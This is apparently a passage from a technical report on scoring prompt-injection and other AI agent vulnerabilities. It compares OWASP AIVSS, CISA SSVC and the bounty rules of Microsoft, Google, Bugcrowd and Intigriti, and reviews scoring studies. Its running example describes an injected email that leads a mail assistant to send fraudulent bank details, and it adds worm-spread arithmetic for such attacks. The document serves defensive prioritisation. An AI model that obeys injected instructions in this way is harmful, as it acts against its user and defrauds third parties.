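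AIVSS ranks two flaws in the same order as CVSS, but with closer scores, if they are in the same agent and have the same factors and threat multiplier. With a factor sum of 8.0, CVSS scores of 4.0 and 9.0 become 8.7 and 9.8, which gives a team no new information about which flaw to fix first. AIVSS can change the order only when the flaws are in different agents, or when their factors, exploit evidence or mitigations differ.

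For the mail assistant, k is 0.485, so AIVSS roughly halves the effect of disagreements about the CVSS score:

| Analyst's view of the flaw | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High integrity and confidentiality impact on the vulnerable system | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| The same impact, but on other systems only | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Low integrity impact | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Low integrity impact, with an unreliable injection and a user who must ask for a summary | 2.3 | 6.0 |

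This could be an advantage if the analysts' disagreements are mostly noise. But the last two rows describe attacks of very different difficulty, and the gap between their scores shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.4.

### Ten examples, seven of them critical

OWASP works through one scenario for each of its ten categories of agent risk, always with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | Change in severity |
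| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Stays Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Stays Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Stays Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | High to Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | High to Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | High to Critical |
| Critical systems (water treatment) | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Medium to Critical |
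| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | Medium to High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | Medium to High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | Low to High |

The CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall into four severity bands, with three flaws rated critical. The AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0 and fall into two bands, with seven flaws rated critical. A company that can fix only a few flaws immediately would have more trouble choosing which ones with AIVSS.

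Amplification hardly changes the order of flaws in OWASP's own examples, although OWASP says it can "significantly reshuffle" that order. Cascading failures overtake identity impersonation, and orchestration exploitation, previously tied with tool misuse, moves slightly ahead of it. Both changes occur within the Critical band, where OWASP tells users to ignore differences. The examples all involve highly capable agents, so a company with a wider range of products might see more reordering.

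The ranking also differs from that of the project's contributors, who in a December 2025 survey ranked access control violation as the most severe category, followed closely by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. The formula puts the goal manipulation example last, partly because OWASP chose a mild scenario in which the assistant only gives inaccurate answers. Each score applies to one scenario and is a poor guide to its whole category.

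The average survey ratings for the ten categories differed by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP argues that this narrow spread justifies a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach". But averages can also be close because respondents' disagreements cancel out. The formula also gives all ten factors the same weight.

The identity impersonation example applies the factors to the wrong party. An attacker uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive, and the factors describe the attacker's agent, including its voice synthesis and ability to deceive. The victim cannot restrict that agent, so the victim cannot act on the uplift.

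### Counting the same feature more than once

OWASP tells assessors to rate the impact on subsequent systems based on everything the agent can reach through its tools and its connections to other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then cover much of the same access. In the tool misuse example, the connection to internal coding tools justifies High impacts on subsequent systems, a full point for the tools factor and another for the multi-agent factor.

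Removing those two points would lower the tool misuse score only from 9.9 to 9.8, because the CVSS score is already close to 10. The double counting raises the score more when the CVSS score is lower. In the cascading failures example, the harm to downstream agents already accounts for two of the three High impacts in the vector. Without the multi-agent point, the score would fall from 9.4 to 9.1.

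Assessors can also count an approval prompt more than once, which lowers the score each time. If the mail assistant's flaw has a Low integrity impact, its CVSS score is 6.9 and its AIVSS score is 8.4. If the supplier then makes the employee approve every outgoing message, User Interaction becomes Active, which reduces the CVSS score to 5.1. Autonomy also drops from 1 to 0, which reduces the factor sum to 4.0. Together, these changes reduce the AIVSS score to 7.0. An assessor who also counts the prompt as partial mitigation would get 5.8, and one who counts it as strong mitigation would get 4.7.

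A model's unpredictability has opposite effects in the two parts of the calculation. CVSS 4.0 lowers the score of an unreliable injection through Attack Requirements, and AIVSS then raises it through the non-determinism factor. Compare two versions of the mail assistant, both with Low integrity impact:

| Model | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable, and the injection always works | 6.9 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
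| Unpredictable, and the injection usually fails | 6.3 | 5.0 | 8.1 |

Both adjustments are defensible, since the owner of an unpredictable agent may find it harder to anticipate what an attacker could make it do. But the first assistant is easier to attack, and the final score does not show this.

The language factor is 1 for almost every flaw of the kind discussed here, because an injected instruction can make an agent use a tool only if natural language drives the agent's actions. The factor therefore raises these flaws' scores without helping to rank them.

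### The water-treatment agent

In OWASP's critical systems example, malware on a maintenance laptop gives false data to an agent that runs a water-treatment plant. The agent shuts down the city's water supply and starts an automated decontamination. The vector is AV:A/AC:L/AT:N/PR:H/UI:N, with High integrity and availability impacts on the vulnerable system and no impact on subsequent systems. The CVSS score is 6.9, which AIVSS raises to 9.2.

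The CVSS vector lists no subsequent impact, which is surprising in a scenario where a city loses its water. An analyst could defend this by treating the agent, pumps and chemical dosing equipment as one system that serves a single purpose. But OWASP treats the pumps as separate from the agent's system in the factors, where it gives the agent a full point for multi-agent interactions because the agent coordinates with "downstream physical infrastructure systems".

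If the pumps are separate, the vector should also show High integrity and availability impacts on subsequent systems. The CVSS score would then be 8.3 instead of 6.9, and the same factors would give an AIVSS score of 9.5. If the plant's owner expected the attack to injure people, it could also use the Safety values in CVSS 4.0, which would give about 9.2 without any uplift. Much of the uplift in this example therefore makes up for harm that the CVSS vector left out.

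AIVSS's formula starts from the base score, so it cannot use the owner's adjusted score. An owner who wants to record possible injuries has to do so outside AIVSS.

### Scores below the "risk floor"

In version 0.5, the factors could make a serious flaw look less severe. OWASP averaged the CVSS score with the factor sum and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier:

AIVSS v0.5 = ((CVSS + factor sum) / 2) × threat multiplier

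OWASP defended the equal weights as transparent and argued that the flaw and the agent around it are equally important. But the old formula gives only 7.7 when applied to the current supply-chain example, which has a CVSS score of 9.3. In version 0.8, OWASP instead describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor" and adds the uplift to it.

Mitigation can still lower the score below that floor. In the supply-chain example, an attacker adds malicious code to an open-source library, and the code takes over the host machine when the agent starts. The score before mitigation is 9.74. Partial mitigation reduces it to 8.1, and strong mitigation reduces it to 6.5, which is rated Medium.

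Strong mitigation multiplies the whole score by 0.67, so a flaw with strong mitigation cannot score above 6.7, even if attackers are already exploiting it. Partial mitigation limits the score to 8.3, which also rules out a critical rating. The assessor's judgement of the defences can affect the score far more than the ten factors do. At a CVSS score of 9.3, changing every factor from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.7, while changing from weak to strong mitigation in the supply-chain example lowers it by 3.2.

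A large reduction may be right if the library runs in a sandbox with no passwords or network access, since the attacker would gain little. CVSS can record such defences through its environmental metrics, where the analyst has to say which impact they reduce. AIVSS reduces the score by a third whatever the defence protects.

OWASP says it chose 0.67 by consensus and will revise it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. It says the factor cannot go lower because no defence can completely remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. That would justify limiting how far the factor reduces the uplift, but the factor also reduces the CVSS score.

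The older formula is still in use. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), a study of a protocol that lets agents make payments, scored 48 threats with version 0.5, and eight reached High in at least one system design. One of its calculations turns a CVSS score of 8.9 into 6.3, which implies a factor sum of 4.0. Version 0.8 would give that threat 9.3. Anyone who publishes an AIVSS score should state the version, since the choice of formula can change a flaw's rating from Medium to Critical.

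### OWASP's replies

OWASP addresses some of these criticisms in its document. It says that the scores are ordinal, so users should not average them or treat the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. It advises users to prioritise by severity band and treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. However, the formula still adds and multiplies labels, which critics also identified as a problem in CVSS. Prioritising by band also makes the compression more serious, because seven of the ten examples then have equal priority.

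By the same rule, the uplift would not affect when a company fixes a flaw that CVSS already rates as Critical, such as the mail assistant's, which goes from 9.3 to 9.6.

OWASP says that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, the owner should reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the technical flaw alone will not lower the score much. In the goal manipulation example, requiring approval for every action and limiting memory to one session would lower the factor sum from 6.5 to 5.5 and the score from 7.1 to 6.3.

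This is good advice for prompt injection, which nobody can patch completely, but it makes less sense for flaws that an ordinary patch can fix. If a perfect fix reduced the CVSS score in this example to 0, the formula would still give 6.3, even though the flaw would be gone.

A valuable restriction can also leave the factors unchanged. Limiting the mail assistant to replying to the current message, with no access to older mail, could lower the CVSS score from 9.3 to 6.9. The tools factor stays at 0.5 because the assistant can still read and write. The AIVSS score falls from 9.6 to 8.4, entirely because of the lower CVSS score.

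The owner can follow the advice only if they know which factors raised the score. Version 0.5 of OWASP's system included the CVSS score and factor sum in every published result. The main text of version 0.8 makes them optional, although its template for machine-readable reports requires them. A customer who receives only "7.1" cannot tell whether to restrict the agent or look for a patch. The supplier should publish all ten factor scores with the CVSS vector.

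OWASP is also working on a companion method that gives a priority instead of a numerical score. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft of the method's decision table.

### Keeping the score current

Westcott doubts that most organisations can use AIVSS. An assessor needs detailed knowledge of the agent, expertise in AI security and a model of the threats the agent faces. The developer is most likely to have this knowledge, but the customer decides which tools to connect and how much autonomy to allow. Westcott works for Spektion, which sells software for monitoring how programs behave, so the company has an interest in the argument. Still, the split in knowledge between developer and customer is a real difficulty. The developer could publish factor scores for the default configuration and let customers change the scores for the factors they control.

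AIVSS does not seem to need a published CVE, although Westcott says it does. None of OWASP's ten scenarios has one, and *Beyond the Mandate* scored threats in a protocol's design. Requiring a CVE would exclude many flaws in hosted assistants. The assessor does need a CVSS 4.0 vector, because OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores. A customer who wanted an AIVSS score for the Copilot flaw that Microsoft scored 7.8 would first have to rescore it under version 4.0.

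OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a change might alter the agent's risk. Westcott counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, between 1 January and mid-July 2026, compared with 115 for the Chrome browser. If 3% of the Codex releases (an assumed figure) changed something relevant, a customer would have to rescore each flaw about 17 times in that period. Software could repeat the arithmetic automatically, but somebody would first have to notice that a release had given the agent a new tool or a longer memory, and update the factors.

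### A flaw, a component or a product

An AIVSS score is meant to rate one flaw in one agent, but the agent's general abilities can account for most of the score. Other proposals rate something larger than a flaw. SARS rates agent skills, which are components that can be added to an agent, and AIRQ rates whole products.

A company choosing between two mail assistants needs a product rating that shows how each one behaves before anyone reports a flaw. A company deciding whether to add a skill for processing invoices needs a rating of that skill. A security team could not use either rating to decide whether to fix the mail assistant's flaw before a database bug. AIVSS is meant to help with that decision, but OWASP warns that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable, even though they use the same scale and severity bands.

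## Priority categories in place of a single number

CVSS, EPSS and OWASP's AIVSS produce numbers, but a security team still has to decide how soon to fix each flaw. An alternative is to sort flaws into a few categories, each linked to a response. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does this for organisations that run software. Microsoft, Google and some bug-bounty platforms have their own categories, and a few of these describe unauthorised actions directly.

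### Decisions instead of scores

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, created SSVC with CISA in 2019. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, the two worked in 2020 on a version for US governments at every level and critical infrastructure operators.

The main argument for SSVC is that people cannot tell from a severity score what to do. A company that uses CVSS has to add its own rule, such as fixing everything above 9.0 within a week, and may have chosen that threshold only because it is a round number. SSVC also avoids doing arithmetic on labels. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, and a table gives a decision for each combination of answers. If managers disagree with one decision, they can change that row without changing the others.

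The system is "stakeholder-specific" because organisations make different decisions. A supplier decides whether to write a patch, and a customer decides when to install it. CISA's *SSVC Calculator* describes separate trees for these two roles. CISA's own tree is closest to the one for coordinators, which handle flaws that affect many other organisations.

### CISA's questions and outcomes

CISA (2022) defines five decision points:

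| Decision point | What the analyst judges | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | Whether attackers are using the flaw now | None, Public PoC (proof of concept), Active |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack | No, Yes |
| Technical impact | How much control or information the attacker gains | Partial, Total |
| Mission prevalence | How much essential work depends on the software | Minimal, Support, Essential |
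| Public well-being impact | How badly people could suffer | Minimal, Material, Irreversible |

The analyst combines the last two answers into a single rating. It is High if the software is essential or the harm is irreversible, Low if both answers are Minimal, and Medium otherwise. This leaves 36 possible combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), which lead to four outcomes:

| Outcome | Response | Combinations |
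| --- | --- | --- |
| Track | Fix the flaw within standard update timelines | 18 |
| Track* | Keep the same timelines but watch the flaw more closely | 4 |
| Attend | Involve supervisors and fix the flaw sooner than usual | 10 |
| Act | Involve senior leaders and fix the flaw as soon as possible | 4 |

All four combinations that lead to Act require active exploitation. CISA expects a public report from a credible source as evidence of this, so a listing in its KEV catalogue would normally be enough. But existing sensors probably miss many injected instructions, so a prompt injection flaw could stay at Attend while attackers are using it. A company that finds a fraudulent payment in its own logs should choose Active without waiting for a public report.

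The Public PoC answer is easier to justify because it covers flaws with a "well-known method of exploitation" as well as those with published attack code. Prompt injection arguably is such a method, even if nobody has published an injection that works against the product.

### One assistant in two county offices

Suppose a county library and a county benefits office use the same mail assistant, which reads each email as it arrives. The library lets it draft replies, which staff check and send. The benefits office also lets it approve housing payments. A researcher then publishes an email that makes the assistant follow a stranger's instructions.

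| Decision point | Library | Benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | Public PoC | Public PoC |
| Automatable | Yes | Yes |
| Technical impact | Total | Total |
| Mission prevalence | Minimal | Essential |
| Public well-being impact | Minimal | Material |
| Mission and well-being combined | Low | High |
| **Outcome** | **Track** | **Attend** |

The supplier would publish the same CVSS base score for both offices. SSVC rates them differently because paying benefits is an essential function of one office, while drafting replies is a convenience for the other. The well-being answer for the benefits office assumes that diverted payments would probably bankrupt several tenants. A milder answer would not change the outcome, because rating the function Essential is enough to make the combined rating High.

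The answers on automation and technical impact are open to dispute, so the next table shows every combination of them.

| Automatable | Technical impact | Library, Public PoC | Library, Active | Benefits office, Public PoC | Benefits office, Active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Partial | Track | Track | Track* | Attend |
| No | Total | Track | Track | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Partial | Track | Attend | Attend | Act |
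| Yes | Total | Track | Attend | Attend | Act |

The library can ignore the dispute until somebody exploits the flaw. For the benefits office, technical impact matters only if the attack cannot be automated.

Limiting the damage does little to lower the benefits office's priority under SSVC. If the office caps each approval at $50, a successful attack costs far less, but CISA tells analysts not to count such controls when they rate mission prevalence. The outcome is still Attend even if the cap reduces the technical impact to Partial. If an official has to approve each payment, the analyst could also change Automatable to No, which would lower the outcome to Track*.

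Unlike a CVSS base score, SSVC can count harm to outsiders, though CISA sets a high threshold. Financial harm is Material only if it will probably bankrupt more than one person, so if the bank-details message costs one customer $25,000, the well-being impact may be Minimal. "Irreversible" covers outcomes such as multiple deaths or the collapse of a financial system, not every action that can't be undone.

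A hosted assistant's customer may have no patch to install, so the practical response to an Attend decision would be to disconnect the payment tool until the supplier fixes the flaw. CISA calls this a workaround and rates a mitigation as difficult if it reduces the system's functions below an acceptable level. Analysts should record that difficulty, but it does not change the outcome.

### Does "automatable" fit injected instructions?

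CISA tells analysts to check four steps of an attack, and one effective barrier at any step is enough for a No. For the mail assistant, the steps are as follows:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The stranger may not know who uses the assistant, but can email everyone whose address is public.
2. **Weaponisation.** The stranger has to write the instructions. If each target needs different wording, a person may have to do this every time. The reusable template from the Gray Swan competition suggests that this is often unnecessary.
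3. **Delivery.** Email normally reaches the inbox, unless a filter recognises the text.
4. **Exploitation.** The model has to follow the instructions.

The fourth step causes the most difficulty. CISA's example of a barrier is randomising a program's memory layout, and training a model to resist injection has a similar purpose. But if the model follows 5% of injected emails, a stranger who sends 10,000 can expect about 500 to succeed without any further work. "Yes" is therefore the better answer, even though any one email will probably fail.

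CISA also suggests asking what would stop an attack from being "wormable", or able to spread by itself. Suppose an injected email makes each assistant forward it to 200 contacts, a quarter of whom use the same product, so it reaches 50 more assistants. At a 5% success rate, an average of 2.5 of them forward it and the attack grows. At 0.5%, the average is 0.25 and the attack soon dies out. The attacker could still automate the original mailing, so an attack can be automatable without being wormable.

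### Total control of a limited assistant

Technical impact handles unreliable attacks better than CVSS does. An attack with a low random chance of giving total control counts as Partial only if the attacker "cannot reasonably make enough attempts" to succeed, so an analyst has to consider how many attempts are practical. A stranger who can send the mail assistant dozens of emails can probably make enough attempts, so unreliability alone would not justify Partial. Partial might be justified if the assistant blocked a sender after two suspicious messages.

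The meaning of total control is less clear. The stranger cannot change the assistant's code or read its access token, which suggests Partial. However, CISA counts a leaked credential as Total if it gives the attacker total control of the component, and a stranger who can make the assistant use any of its tools has much the same power without seeing the token. If the injection can trigger only one tool, Partial seems right.

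CISA measures control relative to the component that contains the flaw, so it rates total control of an assistant that can only write drafts the same as total control of one that can approve payments. The other decision points have to account for the difference, as they do for the two county offices.

A decision table for agents could include whether the agent acts without approval and whether anyone can reverse the action. The SSVC companion to OWASP's AIVSS might eventually add these factors, but it is an unfinished draft, and version 0.8 of AIVSS has no section on SSVC. For now, security teams have to adapt the general tables.

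### Microsoft's severity classes

Suppliers also have to rank the reports they receive, and they can write rules for particular types of flaw. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems divides prompt injection by its effect:

| What the attacker can do | Victim's involvement | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | None | Critical |
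| The same | Some, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the model's output | Not specified | None given |

An action taken in somebody else's name therefore qualifies without anyone having to decide whether sending a message damages integrity. The flaw is Critical if the mail assistant sends the bank-details message as soon as the stranger's email arrives, and probably Important if the employee has to ask for a summary first. It is also probably Important if the employee has to approve the message, whether they read the prompt carefully or click through it.

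Microsoft does not define "privileged actions" in the table. Sending mail from an employee's account seems to qualify because a stranger has no right to do it. By that reasoning, adding a false calendar entry would also be Critical, although it does far less harm. Microsoft calls the classes guidelines and says it also considers ease of exploitation, so its staff have some discretion.

Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, without a severity rating, and does not count extracting the system prompt as a vulnerability. In its vector for the PraisonAI flaw, VulnCheck gave leaked information a High rating and unauthorised tool calls none. Microsoft's classes would give more weight to the tool calls than to the leaked information.

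The severity class also affects what a researcher earns. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, covers the consumer version of Copilot. It lists prompt injection under "inference manipulation", and a complete report can earn these amounts:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| SQL or command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
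| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Incomplete reports earn a tenth of these amounts. Microsoft pays just over a quarter as much for a critical injection that only sends messages as for critical code injection, so researchers have a reason to look for a way to run code instead. If a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest. These incentives may help explain why public records contain so few flaws whose main harm is a sent message or a purchase.

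Microsoft does not normally pay for injections that affect only the attacker, or for types of flaw for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. The second exclusion could cover many injection reports. Microsoft's separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran for a month in early 2026, also excluded insecurely designed agents that users had created. If an employee built the mail assistant in that product and gave it too many permissions, a report about it might earn nothing.

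### Google's "rogue actions"

Google started a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. Its most serious category, rogue actions, covers attacks that "modify the state of the victim's account or data" with a clear effect on security, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) had already named rogue actions as one of the two main risks of agents, alongside the disclosure of sensitive data.

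Rewards depend on the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports these maximums, before bonuses that can raise a payment to $30,000:

| Product tier | Examples | Changing an account or data | Leaking sensitive data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship | Search, Gemini apps, main Workspace applications | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Standard | AI Studio, Jules | $15,000 | $15,000 |

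In its flagship products, Google pays more for an unauthorised action than for a data leak, while Microsoft's consumer programme pays more for a leak. CVSS treats the two alike. The rewards show which reports each company wants most, not how much harm a flaw causes.

SecurityWeek says prompt injections are outside the scope of Google's programme. But heise online's *Google* says Google accepts injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account, such as an attack through a manipulated calendar entry. Both descriptions can be true if Google excludes only injections that affect nothing beyond the model's words. Google (2023) had already applied a similar test to some attacks, such as tampering with a model's training data. These attacks qualified only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data.

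Google has separate rewards for the agent in its Chrome browser. The Hacker News (2025) reports payments of up to $20,000 for injections that carry out rogue actions "without confirmation". For data theft, the condition is that the user had no "effective opportunity" to approve it. The difference could matter because a prompt that shows only "Continue?" provides confirmation but hardly an effective opportunity to approve. Google could use the stricter data-theft wording for actions as well.

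Google will also pay researchers who bypass a mitigation that should have stopped an attack. Such a bypass could earn a reward without qualifying for a CVE under the CVE Program's rule on imperfect detection techniques.

### Whose account and whose loss

Both companies' rules depend on the relationship between the attacker and the account. If a person uses an injection to make an assistant delete their own files, Microsoft's exclusion applies because nobody else is affected. Google's category requires a victim, so the result should be the same.

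If a stranger makes the assistant delete the employee's files, the attack affects another user's account and fits both companies' definitions. It fits even if only the employee is harmed, because the stranger had no right to act for the employee.

The bank-details message also qualifies because it comes from the employee's account, even though the contacts bear most of the loss. Neither definition has a higher category for harm to people other than the account holder, so a message that costs 50 customers their savings could get the same class as one that only embarrasses the employee. The classes avoid the argument about what counts as an integrity loss, but they still leave out much of the damage.

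### A bounty platform's default

Companies without their own reward programmes often use a platform that connects them with researchers. One such platform, Bugcrowd, publishes a taxonomy that gives each type of flaw a starting priority. Version 1.15, from March 2025, rates prompt injection P1, the highest priority, by default. An injection that makes the mail assistant write a nonsensical summary therefore starts at the same priority as one that makes it send the bank details, and a person has to lower the priority of the first.

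This default is useful if companies tend to dismiss injection reports, because it makes somebody look at each one, but it is poor at ranking them. When Bugcrowd introduced its LLM categories in version 1.12, it let the priority vary for prompts that exhaust an application's resources. The same approach would suit prompt injection, whose effects vary just as much.

### Intigriti's line between actions and output

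Intigriti, another bug-bounty platform, argues that only some AI findings need a new scale. In *Beyond CVSS*, Barlow (2026) separates AI security, which concerns a system's data, capabilities and actions, from AI safety, which concerns harmful or misleading behaviour. Barlow says that CVSS can usually score security findings, but that safety findings need a table that the customer helps to write. In such a table, hateful text in marketing for a children's book would rank above the same text on an internal page, though CVSS would treat both alike.

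The mail assistant shows where this division works and where it breaks down:

| Effect of the stranger's email | Barlow's category | How well CVSS fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant forwards a confidential contract | Security | Well, as a loss of confidentiality |
| It sends the bank-details message | Security | Partly, because analysts can defend very different scores |
| It writes a summary that contains the false bank details | Safety, if judged by the output | Partly, because an outsider has corrupted information |
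| It writes an insulting draft | Safety | Poorly |

Barlow's example of a security finding is a chatbot that reveals another customer's order, which is a leak like the forwarded contract. The example does not cover the harder case of an action that leaks nothing, such as the bank-details message.

The false summary is also hard to classify as a safety or security finding. If the employee believes it and pays the stranger, the loss may be the same as if the assistant had paid. Barlow allows CVSS for harmful behaviour that analysts can trace to a technical flaw, so the summary could count as a security finding. Barlow also lists "unsafe tool use" among safety findings, although actions are supposed to belong to security.

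Barlow argues that a bank and an entertainment company could have the same flaw with the same CVSS score but suffer very different harm. This applies to fraudulent payments as much as to offensive text, which suggests that companies should use outcome-based tables for unauthorised actions too, perhaps alongside a CVSS score. Intigriti designs such tables for its customers, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

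Others want a shared scale for harmful output. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity framework modelled on CVSS, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The framework would cover jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. A shared scale would make reports easier to compare, but it would not easily reflect the differences between customers that Barlow wants to measure.

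### What categories cost

Categories make it harder to compare products from different suppliers. If the companies applied their rules to the mail assistant, the results might look like this:

| Effect of the stranger's email | Microsoft | Google | Bugcrowd, version 1.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fraudulent message goes out with no user involvement | Critical | Rogue action | P1 |
| It goes out after the employee asks for a summary | Important | Rogue action | P1 |
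| The assistant only writes a false summary | No severity | Probably out of scope | P1 until someone lowers it |

A customer cannot tell from the labels whether a rogue action is worse than an Important flaw. Analysts can also give the same flaw different CVSS scores, but a published vector shows where they disagree. A label such as Critical shows this only if the supplier explains which rule it applied.

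Suppliers can also change their rules at any time. Microsoft has revised its consumer Copilot programme 16 times since October 2023. Many changes were minor, but in February 2025 it began paying for moderate flaws, and that September it removed a category called model manipulation. Microsoft (2026) said in May that it was keeping its severity criteria for the time being but would continue to review them. Counts of critical flaws may therefore not be comparable from one year to the next.

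Google made a more abrupt change in October 2026, when it stopped accepting product reports in its open-source reward programme. In *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Markovic (2026) attributes the decision to a large number of invalid AI-generated reports. The pause does not affect Google's AI programme, which could face the same problem because false reports of prompt injection are hard to refute.

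SSVC is more stable because an organisation controls its own table. However, half of CISA's combinations lead to Track, so a team with 300 flaws in that category still has to decide which to handle first. It could sort them by EPSS or CVSS, but that would bring back numerical scores for the less urgent work.

The analyst also needs local knowledge. CISA offers no "unknown" answer and tells analysts to make the most reasonable assumption from past events. That is difficult when an assistant is new and employees can connect tools themselves. A benefits office analyst who does not know that the finance team has enabled payment approval may rate mission and well-being as Low and assign Track instead of Attend. The supplier may not know either. Before using the tree, the office needs a current list of its assistants, the tools each can call and the actions each can take without approval.

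## What studies have found about the scores

Analysts can defend scores from 5.3 to 10.0 for the flaw in the mail assistant, and FIRST's rules do not settle which is right. Evidence about how the scores perform could help. A rating system is reliable if different people, or one person on different days, give the same flaw the same score, and valid if flaws with higher scores are worse.

A scoring system can be reliable without being valid. If ten analysts all give 5.3 to both a false calendar entry and an unwanted laptop purchase, they agree perfectly, but their scores don't reflect that the purchase did more damage. Disagreement between raters, however, limits how valid their scores can be. If raters' errors are random and independent, the correlation between one rater's scores and true severity cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two raters' scores. If two analysts'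 scores correlate at 0.64, each analyst's scores could correlate with true severity at 0.80 at most.

### Fifty-six attacks under four systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, investigated whether existing scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. They scored 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and the extraction of training data. They used CVSS, SSVC, DREAD (which averages five ratings out of 10) and the OWASP Risk Rating (which combines likelihood and impact). Three language models supplied the ratings, and the researchers checked the models' reasoning and averaged the results.

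Many ratings hardly varied across the 56 attacks. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of them, and SSVC's Exploitation value was "proof of concept" for 53. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models.

The final CVSS scores varied more than this conclusion suggests. The eight prompt injection attacks scored 5.9, 5.9, 6.5, 6.9, 6.9, 7.5, 8.2 and 9.3, which covers three severity bands. The conclusion is based on examining each metric separately within each type of attack. It fits the model extraction attacks better, since they received just two scores, 6.8 and 8.6, which differ only because of Attack Complexity. SSVC separated the attacks least, placing 47 of the 56 at Immediate, its top priority for suppliers.

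The scores may vary little because the metrics are too coarse, which is most plausible for SSVC, where each question has only two or three answers. The attacks may also be alike. If researchers collect attacks that work over the internet, the correct Attack Vector rating is Network nearly every time, and a good system should give similar attacks similar ratings.

The third possibility is that the language models caused it. GPT-4o at first gave identical OWASP ratings to two different attacks, and changed three of them after the researchers asked for "objective and distinct evaluations". Some of the variation therefore exists only because the researchers asked for it. Averaging the models' scores reduces variation. If one model rates two attacks three points apart and the other two rate them the same, the averages are only one point apart.

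The researchers tested their method on nine older CVEs that already had scores. The models reproduced the published CVSS vector exactly for seven but matched all the SSVC answers for only one. The CVSS result may overstate the models' accuracy, because they could have seen those vectors in training.

The study cannot separate the three explanations. Having human raters score the same attacks would show how much the models contributed, and using a more varied set of attacks would test the metrics. Variation also doesn't show that scores are valid, since random numbers would vary more than any of these scores. Testing validity requires an independent measure of how bad each attack is, which this study lacks.

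Few of the 56 attacks involve an unauthorised action. The closest is indirect prompt injection, which scored 5.9, while a direct injection that tells the model to ignore its instructions scored 7.5. The indirect attack scored lower because the models rated it more complex and dependent on a user. By contrast, Microsoft's reward rules normally exclude injections that affect only the attacker, as many direct ones do.

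### Malicious skills and a rival score

Agent skills are add-on components that contain instructions and sometimes code. In *SkillVetBench*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read each skill's files and fill in a CVSS 4.0 vector and SARS, their own score for agent skills. SARS includes a rating for whether an action can be undone, and a sent message counts as irreversible.

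The next table gives the average scores for 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones. The SARS column shows the result of applying the published formula to the average ratings in each category.

| Type of skill | Mean CVSS 4.0 | Mean SARS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.6 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.3 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.2 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.7 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.2 |
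| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.1 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.1 |
| No issue | 0.00 | 1.7 |

Both systems give every malicious category a higher average score than the harmless skills, so they pass a minimal test of validity. Hossain and colleagues also argue that CVSS misses dangers in a skill's instructions, citing its low average scores for data exposure and supply chain attacks.

The averages only partly support this. SARS scores are higher than CVSS scores, but the order of the categories is almost the same. Only the bottom two swap, and their SARS averages differ by about 0.02. A team that ranked these categories by SARS would therefore make nearly the same choices as one that used CVSS. The agreement is weak evidence for either system, because one model produced both sets of ratings from the same prompt.

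CVSS can express data exposure as a loss of confidentiality. In version 4.0, a remote attack with no obstacles and High confidentiality impact on the vulnerable system scores 8.7. An average of 1.84 suggests that the model often missed the leak or rated it minor. Averages can also combine widely different scores. The reported 3.57 for prompt injection skills, for example, could mean that about half scored 6.9 and the rest scored 0.

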